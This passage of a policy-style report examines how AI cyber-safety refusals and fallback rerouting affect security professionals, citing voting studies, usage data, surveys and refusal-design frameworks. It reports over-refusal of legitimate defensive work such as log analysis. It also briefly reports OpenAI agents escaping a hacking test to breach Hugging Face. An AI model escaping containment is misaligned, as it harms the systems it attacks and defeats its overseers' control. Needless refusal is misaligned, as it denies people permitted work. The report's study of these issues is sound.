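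The Pro subscriber whose logs showed GPT-5.2 said they noticed rerouting "pretty quickly" after the first time. This may be true, but the subscriber could count only the times they noticed.

In security work, a weaker answer can look the same as a correct one. Suppose the library maintainer asks a model to search her code for other flaws, and a false alarm sends the request to a weaker model that misses one. She gets a clean report, just as she would if the code were safe. The gap in ability can be large, as it was between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the OSS-Fuzz test. The maintainer might complain bitterly about a refused crash file that delayed her by an hour, but never learn about the missed flaw.

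### How to compare perception with loss

Users' reports can overstate how often rerouting happens and still miss some real cases. Suppose a company reroutes some sessions to a weaker model, and after each of 1,000 sessions asks the user whether this happened. It happened in 100 of them. Users say yes in 60 of those and in 90 of the other 900, so they report 150 reroutings but miss 40 of the real ones.

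To calculate such figures for security users, a company would need to log whether a safeguard triggered in each session, which model answered and what kind of work the user was doing, then match the logs with what users reported at the time. Publishing how the rate varies between users would also help, since an average could hide a few people whose work stops constantly. Security teams could do a smaller version themselves. Codex records changes of model in its session files, according to Daniel Vaughan, so a team could compare those files with notes its staff made during the work.

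Researchers would need a blind comparison to measure how much worse the fallback model's answers were, because logs can't show this. They could give defenders realistic tasks, randomly assign each task to the main model or the fallback, and hide which one answered. The defenders would rate the help they received, and independent experts would grade the finished work. To measure how much of the perceived degradation comes from the fallback notice alone, researchers could display the notice in some trials while the main model kept answering. Participants would have to agree in advance that some notices might be false.

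Nobody appears to have published either kind of study for cyber safeguards. The Codex team's 2025 investigation came closest in method. The team traced individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the answers, and modelled how user retention varied with the model, software version, hardware and subscription plan. OpenAI could presumably include safeguard triggers in a similar retention analysis, since it already records them to enforce its rules. But the team was investigating general quality, and it finished more than three months before OpenAI put cyber filters on GPT-5.3-Codex.

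## How refusals affect which model people choose

Studies of general users clearly show that people prefer an answer to a refusal, but they provide much less evidence on whether refusals make people switch providers. Few participants are likely to be security professionals, so the results apply only partly to defenders.

### Votes between two answers

The most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. The models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date.

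Pasch sorted the answers into five types. In a refusal, the model withholds the answer, while in a disclaimer it adds a caution but still attempts the task. Either can be ethical, if the model cites safety, law or propriety, or technical, if it cites its own limits.

| Type of answer | Example | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The capital of France | 36% | – |
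| Ethical disclaimer | A betting formula, with a warning about gambling | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | A guess at a football line-up, with a caution | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | No gold price, for lack of live data | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | No help with hacking a computer | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win only 36 per cent of the time because about a third of their comparisons end in a tie.

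To label so many answers, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a small language model. These 3,500 came from comparisons that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". On answers set aside for testing, the model agreed with the hand labels 88 per cent of the time. An answer counted as an ethical refusal if it declined the task and cited an ethical reason, even if it also cited a technical one or offered an alternative.

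Voters unsurprisingly prefer an answer to a refusal. The gap between technical and ethical refusals is more interesting, since neither gives the user an answer. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit but find an ethical refusal patronising. That may be right, but the prompts also differ, so part of the gap could come from the quality of the competing answer. If one model admits that it can't look up the gold price and the other gives a figure, the figure may be invented, and a sensible voter might choose the refusal. But if one model declines to write an edgy joke, the other can still provide what the user asked for.

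Ethical refusals also tied 41 per cent of the time, probably often because both models had refused. The library maintainer could also get two refusals if she switched between the strictest models in the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, which all refused such files.

People penalised refusals less when the request looked clearly harmful. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30 per cent of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11 per cent of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7 per cent on the others, rising to 15 per cent on prompts flagged as seeking help with illegal activity.

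Defenders probably don't share this tolerance. Some visitors who ask a public test site for help with a crime presumably want to see whether the model refuses. A penetration tester's request might trigger the same flag, but she knows her work is authorised and she needs the result. She probably reacts more like someone refused a harmless joke, though she has more at stake.

Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in the win rate, compared with 1.6 points for a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's subject. Refusals tend to be short, so one standard deviation is probably a large change in their length. Longer refusals may also contain alternatives, in which case voters were rewarding help rather than wording. Experiments that compare ways of refusing, such as the one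 by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Let Them Down Easy!*, can better separate the effects of help and wording.

Even a severe penalty for refusing hardly affects a model's overall standing if refusals are rare. Ethical refusals made up 2.7 per cent of the answers in Pasch's data. Their win rate was 28 points below that of normal answers, so they lowered the average win rate by less than one point. For a defender whose model refused 30 per cent of requests, the same penalty would lower the average win rate by about eight points.

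Fallback should reduce the penalty further, because a reply from Opus 4.8 is what Pasch would call a normal answer, though it comes from a weaker model.

### From votes to market shares

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how refusals affect competition, using votes from the same site. It relies on a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for explaining how people pick one option from several. Each option gets a score for how much users value it, and researchers find the scores that best explain the choices people made. The higher an option's score, the more likely users are to choose it. Researchers can then enter a different refusal rate for a company and recalculate how often users would choose its model.

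Suppose, in an invented example much simpler than their model, that users score an answer from a proprietary model, whose owner keeps the parameters private, at 2, an answer from a weaker open-weight model at 1, and a refusal at −1. The usual formula for the proprietary model's share is e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*o*), where *p* and *o* are the two models' average scores. On safe prompts, where neither model refuses, its share is 73 per cent. If it refuses 60 per cent of risky prompts and the open-weight model refuses none, its average score on them falls to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, and its share drops to 31 per cent.

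| Proprietary model's share | Only the proprietary model refuses | Both models refuse 60% of risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 73% | 73% |
| Risky prompts | 31% | 60% |
| User with 10% risky prompts | 69% | 72% |
| User with 60% risky prompts | 48% | 65% |

Kireyev and Vitorino find the same pattern in the real votes. Proprietary models give better answers and hold larger shares, but they refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If a regulator required the same refusal policy for every model, open models could lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

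The reasoning fits security work quite well, since the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested almost never refused. A defender also resembles the user in the last row more than the one in the row above, and would have much more reason to look for another model. But switching helps her only if the other model is good enough, since a proof of concept that doesn't work is no better for her than a refusal.

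The shares also need careful reading because people chose between two free answers on the same screen. Nobody had to pay for a second subscription or ask an employer's permission. In ordinary use, a professional whose model refuses doesn't see another model's answer beside the refusal, so she may not know that another model would have helped.

Kireyev and Vitorino also allow for the possibility that refusals change what people ask. A defender who expects a refusal may write the exploit herself. Her provider would then lose some of her use without any competitor gaining it.

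### What developers and companies actually use

Usage records show which models people choose when they are paying. Several studies use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface and switch between them with little technical work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users quickly, that their usage settled within weeks, and that apps commonly used several models at once.

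A larger study that replaced the earlier one suggests that multihoming, or using several models, is more limited than it had appeared. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added records of firms buying models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of the firms with several models concentrated over 90 per cent of their use in one. The researchers think most were experimenting rather than relying on different models for different jobs.

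The small share of work that a firm sends outside its main model could matter a lot for security. Suppose a software company sends 95 per cent of its work to one model and the other 5 per cent to a model that will write exploits. In the Azure data, the company would appear to be only experimenting with the second model, even if the first provider had lost all of the company's exploit work. The data don't record what firms asked or whether a model refused, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

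The Azure figures also count models rather than providers, so a firm using two OpenAI models counts as using several. Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models during the period studied, so a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and bought Claude elsewhere may count as using only one model.

When users move to a new model, they often stay with the same company. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rivals such as GPT-4o was barely affected. A fall in one model's traffic therefore doesn't by itself show that users have left the company. For example, if use of Fable fell after Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, some of its users could have switched to Opus 5.

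A surge in use of a permissive model doesn't necessarily mean that people left stricter ones, because the added use could come from new work. Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI, gained a large share of OpenRouter traffic within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by free access in a popular coding app. Demirer and colleagues saw no change in the usage trends of the other leading models, so the new model seems to have added use rather than taken it from competitors.

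Lower prices alone don't seem to move many users from proprietary to open models. Open models cost about 87 per cent less than proprietary ones with similar benchmark scores, but in December 2025 they handled only about a quarter of the text on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss differences in ability, or that customers care about reputation, privacy and support. Any of these could also lead a security team to tolerate some refusals.

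*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimated the size of this divide using data from August 2025 to February 2026. If one open product became 10 per cent more expensive, demand for another open product would rise by about 1.3 per cent on average, but demand for a proprietary one would rise by less than 0.1 per cent. The same holds in the other direction. The figures depend on Lisk's assumptions, including a guess about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, but the divide remained when Lisk varied that guess.

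This is consistent with Kireyev and Vitorino. A customer who values the better model may pay a higher price for it, but if it refuses a job, she can't get that job done with it at any price unless she qualifies for verified access. Defenders could therefore switch from proprietary to open models for refused work even if very few customers switch to save money.

### What users say about switching

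Two surveys from 2026 covered why people use several assistants. Neither reports results for security staff.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June and weighted the results to represent adults who use AI. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent had different main assistants for different kinds of task. The figure was 51 per cent among people whose main assistant was Claude. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users overall but was used for a third of coding tasks, so people do choose by task.

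*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Its sample is probably closer to security staff than Zou's, because over a quarter of those who gave their occupation were software developers, but it is much less representative. Of 170 active users, 82 per cent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months.

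The researchers also asked what people found most frustrating. Of 170 answers, 38 concerned invented facts. Censorship, which included refusals of legitimate requests, came second with 26, ahead of forgotten context, usage limits and slow responses. The complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude.

Those two nevertheless had among the highest satisfaction scores, at about 3.8 out of 5. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, but their satisfaction with Grok was 3.5. Only 26 people rated Grok, so the difference could be chance, but the results fit the idea that a permissive policy attracts some users without making up for everything else they want from an assistant.

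Awan and colleagues asked respondents to name a frustration, so even satisfied users had a reason to mention one. In the survey, 14 of 45 Claude users had changed their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT, but it didn't establish whether refusals played any part in those changes.

The survey did ask paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Of 69 who paid for ChatGPT, about 44 per cent said they would keep their plan, 22 per cent would downgrade, 20 per cent would switch to a competitor and 14 per cent would stop using AI tools. People don't always do what they predict, but a similar question about refusals would be useful. Researchers could ask security staff what they would do if their model began refusing one request in ten, then check six months later what those who had met refusals did.

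### Why losing a comparison isn't losing a customer

A voter in the Arena judges a single answer, while a customer deciding whether to leave a model has to consider all the work she does with it, including the requests it doesn't refuse. She can also keep the model and use another alongside it.

Suppose a consultant has 200 tasks a month. Each task is worth $10 to her if her current model does it and $8 if a rival does it, but the rival never refuses. Each subscription costs $20 a month. If her current model refuses 10 per cent of her tasks, it is worth $1,780 a month to her after the subscription (180 × $10 − $20), while the rival is worth $1,580. If she pays for both and uses the rival only for refused tasks, the total is $1,920, so she should keep her current model and add the rival. The same calculation gives the best choice at other refusal rates.

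| Extra monthly cost of using two providers | Keep the current model only | Use both | Leave for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below about 1% refused | About 1% to 95% | Above 95% |
| $200 | Below about 14% refused | About 14% to 45% | Above 45% |

If using two providers is easy, a security professional who meets refusals will use both at almost any refusal rate, and she has little reason to close her account with the first. If a second provider adds expense or effort, she tolerates more refusals before adding one, but she also leaves the first provider at a lower refusal rate, because keeping both isn't worth it. The figures are invented, and a larger difference in quality between the models would change all the refusal rates at which she adds a provider or leaves one.

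Switching models could take a security team considerable extra work and money. A penetration tester may need her client's permission before sending the client's code to another company. Her employer may have to review the new provider's security, and she may have to rebuild scripts that depend on the old one. With an open-weight model she could keep the code in-house, but someone would have to buy and maintain the hardware. Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible because users can open another browser tab, which may be true of casual use but poorly describes a team handling confidential code.

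Zou points out that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files also make it harder to leave an AI system. A security team might have months of notes about its network in one system, and the team would have to decide which were safe to copy to another.

The person who encounters refusals may not be the one who decides whether to renew the subscription. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provided 72 per cent of paid Copilot plans and about a third of paid Claude plans. If a company has 1,000 licences and ten of them belong to penetration testers, all ten testers could stop using the model without the company cancelling anything. They might still have disproportionate influence, because many companies ask security staff to approve new software. But under an annual contract, even a successful complaint might not affect the provider's revenue until the following year.

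## Whether defenders leave after refusals

No security team appears to have said publicly that it closed its account with a provider because of refusals. Several have moved specific tasks to another model, which the provider may hardly notice. People who predict that refusals will drive professionals away are usually predicting what others will do.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented move followed a break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents worked their way through the company's internal systems. They turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

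According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the attack left more than 17,000 events in the logs. The company wanted its own AI agents to read them all, reconstruct what had happened, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through their commercial APIs, but the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

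The company didn't name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic's published categories list log analysis and incident response as benign, so at least some of the blocks were probably mistakes or part of the safety margin. Fable had come back only days earlier with its stricter July classifier.

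This was a diverted task, and it doesn't show that Anthropic lost a customer. Hugging Face hasn't said it cancelled anything. It reported the problem to the providers, as a customer who expects to stay might do, and wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Calling it churn would require knowing whether the company's spending on Claude fell in the following months.

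Hugging Face saw a second benefit in the switch, because no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. A cautious team might have preferred that arrangement even if Fable had answered every question. Refusals clearly prompted the move, but reducing them might not bring this kind of work back.

Hugging Face also works with open-weight models every day, so it could switch about as easily as any company could. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has a commercial interest in them too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further than Hugging Face's own disclosure, using the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle.

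Accounts differ on whether the switch slowed the company down. Cisco Talos says it delayed the response. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, says in a post for SANS that the switch came mid-incident and calls the trouble "response friction". But according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), the team used GLM 5.2 in a forensic review after containing the intrusion, in which case a delay would have mattered less.

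Hugging Face gives no figure for lost time. It says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, but it seems to be comparing this with ordinary investigation rather than with a hosted model that answered immediately. The team may well have lost some time by switching and still finished much sooner than it would have with a manual investigation.

### Other work that has moved

Crowdfense deals in undisclosed software flaws. Its chief technology officer, Paolo Stagno, says in the InternetUA report that his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering. They look for flaws and write exploits with local models so that the material never leaves the company's control. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have good reason to keep this work local even if cloud models never refused it.

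In the same report, Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, argues that current policies push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models, particularly the GLM family. He may be right, but this is his opinion about other people's choices, and he doesn't give a count of how many have moved. InternetUA also says that some teams switch to local models after repeated refusals, but it gives no numbers either.

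Herman Õunapuu wrote in his techtipsy post that he turned to open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 hosted in the EU, after Claude Code stopped his one-line fix. Refusals seem to have been his main reason for switching, though he doesn't say that he cancelled Claude. He didn't need to buy hardware because another company ran the models.

TechTarget reports that 15 companies that sell security products formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks.) The alliance has proposed a design that keeps security data separate from the AI models, so that a product can automatically switch to another model when one declines a request.

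Refusals are only one of the reasons these companies are adding models. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, tested several models on complex systems and found that none detected more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and that the major models found surprisingly different ones. A company that wanted to catch more vulnerabilities would therefore use several models even if none of them refused.

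### Keeping a second model ready

Cisco Talos wants security teams, rather than their providers, to have the final say over what their AI may do. It advises them either to use a model that won't refuse or to have a fallback ready for when their main model does. This is a different kind of fallback from Anthropic's, because the customer chooses the second model. It suggests four ways to arrange this:

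- **Host a model privately.** No outside company can then impose refusals, but graphics processors can take months to obtain and few security teams have the staff to run them.
- **Rent capacity.** Companies such as Baseten and Together AI will run a customer's chosen model without adding refusals of their own. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared machines can bring the filters back.
- **Add a gateway.** The team keeps its main cloud model, and software sends anything that model refuses to a smaller one the team controls.
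- **Share a model across an industry.** Members split the cost, but they have to agree on rules, and they would all need the model at once if someone attacked the whole sector.

The gateway would make churn especially hard to see. Once a team has installed one, a refusal causes little delay and nobody has to decide whether to leave. The provider may not even see a drop in security requests, because the gateway still tries the main model first.

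The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also recommends preparing a self-hosted model before an incident, and Lee says in his SANS post that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". These recommendations all draw on the Hugging Face case, so they are not separate evidence that refusals are driving defenders away. After the same incident, WWT instead advised companies to get a verified account before the next one, and companies that follow that advice would remain customers.

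### How good the open-weight alternative is

A second model is useful only if it can do the work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the cyber abilities of two open-weight models from 2026 with those of older closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

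| | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short security tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one simulated attack (about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 | $1.19 |
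| Average cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM 5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

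A lag of a few months may not matter much to a blocked defender who switches to an open model. She would get roughly what the best models offered in early 2026, and by the success formula given earlier, a weaker model that answers can outperform a stronger one whose fallback also refuses. A red team on a long job would lose more, because open models were furthest behind on long tasks. A defender with verified access would also lose more, because she would give up a stronger model that already answers her requests.

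AISI mostly measured skill at attacking, so its results are little help in judging how well a model reads logs after a break-in. Hugging Face's experience is more relevant to that job, but the company didn't publish a comparison of GLM 5.2's findings with another model's, so nobody outside the company can tell how much GLM 5.2 missed.

The estimate also dates from July, and estimates of this gap go out of date quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

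In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee describe a September finding by an American AI developer. The developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Mythos Preview came out in April, so the lag was about five months, which is within AISI's range. AISI had warned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's large jump in ability, but this one seems to have done so, at least in exploit development.

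#### Costs and risks of switching

GLM 5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs roughly 750 gigabytes of memory just to load, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut that to about 380 gigabytes. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure says four of Nvidia's small Spark computers are enough for incident analysis. With 128 gigabytes each, they could hold the compressed version, although it would probably run slowly.

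A small team probably wouldn't switch just to save money. By AISI's figures, GLM 5.2 costs about $9 less per task than Opus 4.6, so a team that ran 50 such tasks a month would save around $450, much less than an analyst's salary. A security vendor running a million tasks would save about $9 million, and might switch even if it never encountered a refusal.

Switching also brings security risks. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that someone could exploit later. Running a model locally stops its developer from seeing the data, but it doesn't remove a flaw built into the model. Sherman still opposes a blanket ban on Chinese models, because it would have denied Hugging Face the tool that worked. He wants security practitioners to test both American and Chinese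 models for weaknesses, including how easily an attacker can hijack them. That test is especially relevant to incident responders, because they give the model text that an attacker wrote.

Teams that rely on Chinese models might also be unable to get later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Copies that teams have already downloaded would keep working.

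### Evidence against a strong effect

Security leaders wanted Fable 5 back after the June shutdown, despite its safeguards. Within two days, more than 40 people had signed an open letter asking for its return, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led the effort. The signatories acknowledged that Fable's strict guardrails had been a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", but still said that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

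The signatories also argued that GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the government. So they knew about alternatives, including an open-weight one, and still wanted Fable, which is reasonable evidence that a strict filter doesn't make a model worthless to security leaders.

Signing a letter takes almost no effort, however, and someone could sign it while using Kimi for refused work. Stamos, for one, also had a wider objection, telling Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

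The version of Fable that returned in July was also stricter. Stamos thought the White House had reacted to Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which he defended as useful to security teams. The July classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers had used to get a proof of concept. The petition therefore shows what security leaders thought of the June version, and some of them may have liked the July version less.

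Explanations of why American companies adopt Chinese models don't emphasise refusals either. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to the best models. In an April letter to Airbnb, the committee (2026) quoted the company's chief executive as saying that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". A July letter in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) gives much the same reasons.

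These findings are evidence against the idea that refusals are driving the wider market towards Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence about defenders. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Those jobs rarely involve exploits. If a few thousand penetration testers had switched to GLM for work that other models refused, an investigation focused on these companies probably wouldn't have found them.

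Price and permissiveness are also hard to separate, because Chinese models tend to be both cheaper and more permissive. TechRadar's *China's up to 100x cost advantage is reshaping the AI race* argues that part of the price gap reflects lighter default guardrails. A security manager who says a model is cheaper may also like that it refuses less.

Some professionals would have moved to open-weight models even without refusals, as they learned to use them better. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that vulnerability researchers were getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even though these were weaker than the best closed models. Growing use of GLM among security researchers could therefore reflect improving skills as well as frustration with refusals.

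### How a provider could test for an effect

A provider could compare retention for security accounts and other accounts before and after it introduced a new classifier. Retention is the share of accounts active at the start of a three-month period that are still active at the end. The following figures are invented.

| | Retention before | Retention after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security accounts | 92% | 86% | −6 points |
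| Other accounts | 92% | 90% | −2 points |

Something made both groups less likely to stay. If it lowered the security group's retention by 2 points as well, the classifier accounts for the remaining 4 points, or 40 accounts in every 1,000. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It works only if retention in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the classifier, so the company should check whether the groups' retention moved together in earlier periods.

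Before introducing the classifier, the company would have to decide which accounts count as security accounts. If it sorted them afterwards, it would miss some of the most important cases, because accounts whose users had moved their exploit work elsewhere would no longer look like security accounts.

It would also need many accounts. If each percentage came from a separate sample of 1,000, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a 4-point difference would run from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. With samples of 200, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, so a real 4-point effect could easily go undetected.

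Retention alone would also miss users who keep their accounts but move some of their work elsewhere, so the company should count the security tasks that each account completed. Counting requests would be misleading, because blocked users may try again and a gateway keeps sending requests that another model ends up answering. If completed tasks fell, the company would have to ask professionals where the work had gone, since some would have done it by hand.

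The summer of 2026 would be an especially poor time to run the comparison, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the shutdown, which leaves almost no "before" period. Several other things could also distort the result.

| What else happened | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Fable was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July | Teams may have found another model because Fable was gone, and never moved back |
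| Fable returned on the same day as its new classifier | Customers glad to have the model back could hide losses caused by the classifier |
| Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July | Security teams may have left for a better or cheaper model |
| Anthropic released Opus 5 in July | A move from Fable to Opus 5 would look like a loss if the company counted models instead of accounts |
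| Prices differed between providers | Security agents that read huge logs may be more sensitive to price than other users |
| Hugging Face published its advice on 16 July | Teams that had never met a refusal may have set up their own model as a precaution |
| The July classifier also flagged more routine coding | Other accounts may have left because of it too, which would make the estimated effect too small |
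| Some professionals had verified access | Including them would dilute the effect on those without it |
| Some customers had annual contracts | They couldn't leave until months later |

A classifier change released without a new model would make a better test. The company could introduce it for a random half of eligible accounts and delay it for the rest. Both halves would face the same prices and rival launches, so a difference in retention would be much easier to attribute to the classifier. Withholding protection at random might be hard to justify for dangerous requests, but less so for requests within the safety margin.

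Researchers could also use past records to test whether refusals drive defenders away, without changing anyone's safeguards, through a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.50. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are probably very similar, but only the second gets blocked. If 80 per cent of users just below the line did security work on the service the following week, and 77 per cent of those just above it did, the block probably reduced the return rate by about 3 percentage points.

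It would measure the effect of a single borderline block, though, and a professional who has been blocked 50 times may react quite differently to the next one. It would also leave out anyone who expected a refusal and took the request straight to another model, because the filter would never have scored that request.

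## How to design a refusal that defenders can work with

A provider that wants to keep its security customers can change which requests it refuses and what people get when it refuses. Refusing fewer requests would mostly help people whose work the provider never meant to block. A better refusal could also help a penetration tester whose work the provider does mean to block, by saving her time or pointing her to another way of doing the job.

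### Judging the request instead of the person

Filters often judge a request by its topic or the user's stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the request's technical content instead. Most of its authors work at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the research.

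A test of three leading models shows why stated purpose is a poor guide. All three complied when asked to search a company's cloud storage for files with names containing words like "password", download them and wipe the last day's access logs. They all refused to perform the same actions when the request began with an openly malicious statement.

The refusals were surely right, and the models were wrong to comply with the plain version. Judging requests by content would therefore make some models stricter. Ignoring stated intent completely also seems to discard useful information, because attackers have no reason to invent a bad motive. A provider could disregard claims of good intent and still refuse anyone who admits to bad intent.

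Under the framework, experts rate each request on five parameters. The last column gives their ratings for a harmless example, a request to review an organisation's DNS settings and suggest changes that would make its web addresses and email harder to forge.

| Parameter | Question | Scale in the paper | DNS request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Four levels, from almost none to nearly all | Almost none |
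| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm? | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise would the answer show? | Four levels, from non-expert to expert | Practitioner (3 to 10 years' experience) |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve the user's security? | Four levels, from negligible to essential | Significant |
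| Expected frequency | How often would legitimate users ask for this? | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common | Quite uncommon |

The company's own summary, Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, simplifies every scale to low, moderate and high.

A provider needs a policy to turn the ratings into decisions. The strictest of the paper's three example policies uses only two of the five parameters, and allows a request if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The experts rated the DNS request's risk as medium, presumably because bad settings could take a company's website and email offline, so this policy refuses it. The other two policies use all five parameters and allow it. Linder and colleagues don't recommend the strict policy and say it would block many useful defensive requests.

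A topic ban would also miss differences that the ratings capture. In one pair of examples, the user wants a script to run every time a machine starts or someone logs in. One request concerns Windows and the other a Cisco network device, but standard catalogues of attack techniques classify them identically. Ordinary administrators often do this on Windows, and antivirus software would probably notice abuse. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier because it takes more expertise, has fewer legitimate uses and is harder to detect.

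The frequency rating could cause trouble for specialists. Suppose a request would contribute meaningfully to an attack, carries medium risk, needs only basic expertise and has a significant defensive benefit. The middle policy allows it if defenders make such requests fairly often, but refuses it if they rarely do. An incident responder might make her most urgent request only twice a year.

The library maintainer might not get her malformed image file either. A provider could reasonably rate her request as a meaningful contribution with medium risk and, because it concerns a single flaw, a moderate defensive benefit. The closest combinations of ratings in the paper are allowed only under the most permissive policy. A provider that used the framework could still refuse her, but it would know which ratings led to the refusal.

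### What the framework hasn't shown

Linder and colleagues built the framework from expert judgement and haven't tested it on live traffic or with users. Experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, rated them, and looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They added parameters until no obvious pairs remained. This is a sensible way to build a framework, but it doesn't show how many false positives a filter based on the framework would produce.

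The ratings are partly subjective. For example, the experts disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from the file in which Windows networks store account passwords. The researchers call the frequency ratings "highly subjective" and think they should come from usage data. A provider would also need software to rate requests automatically, which the researchers leave to others.

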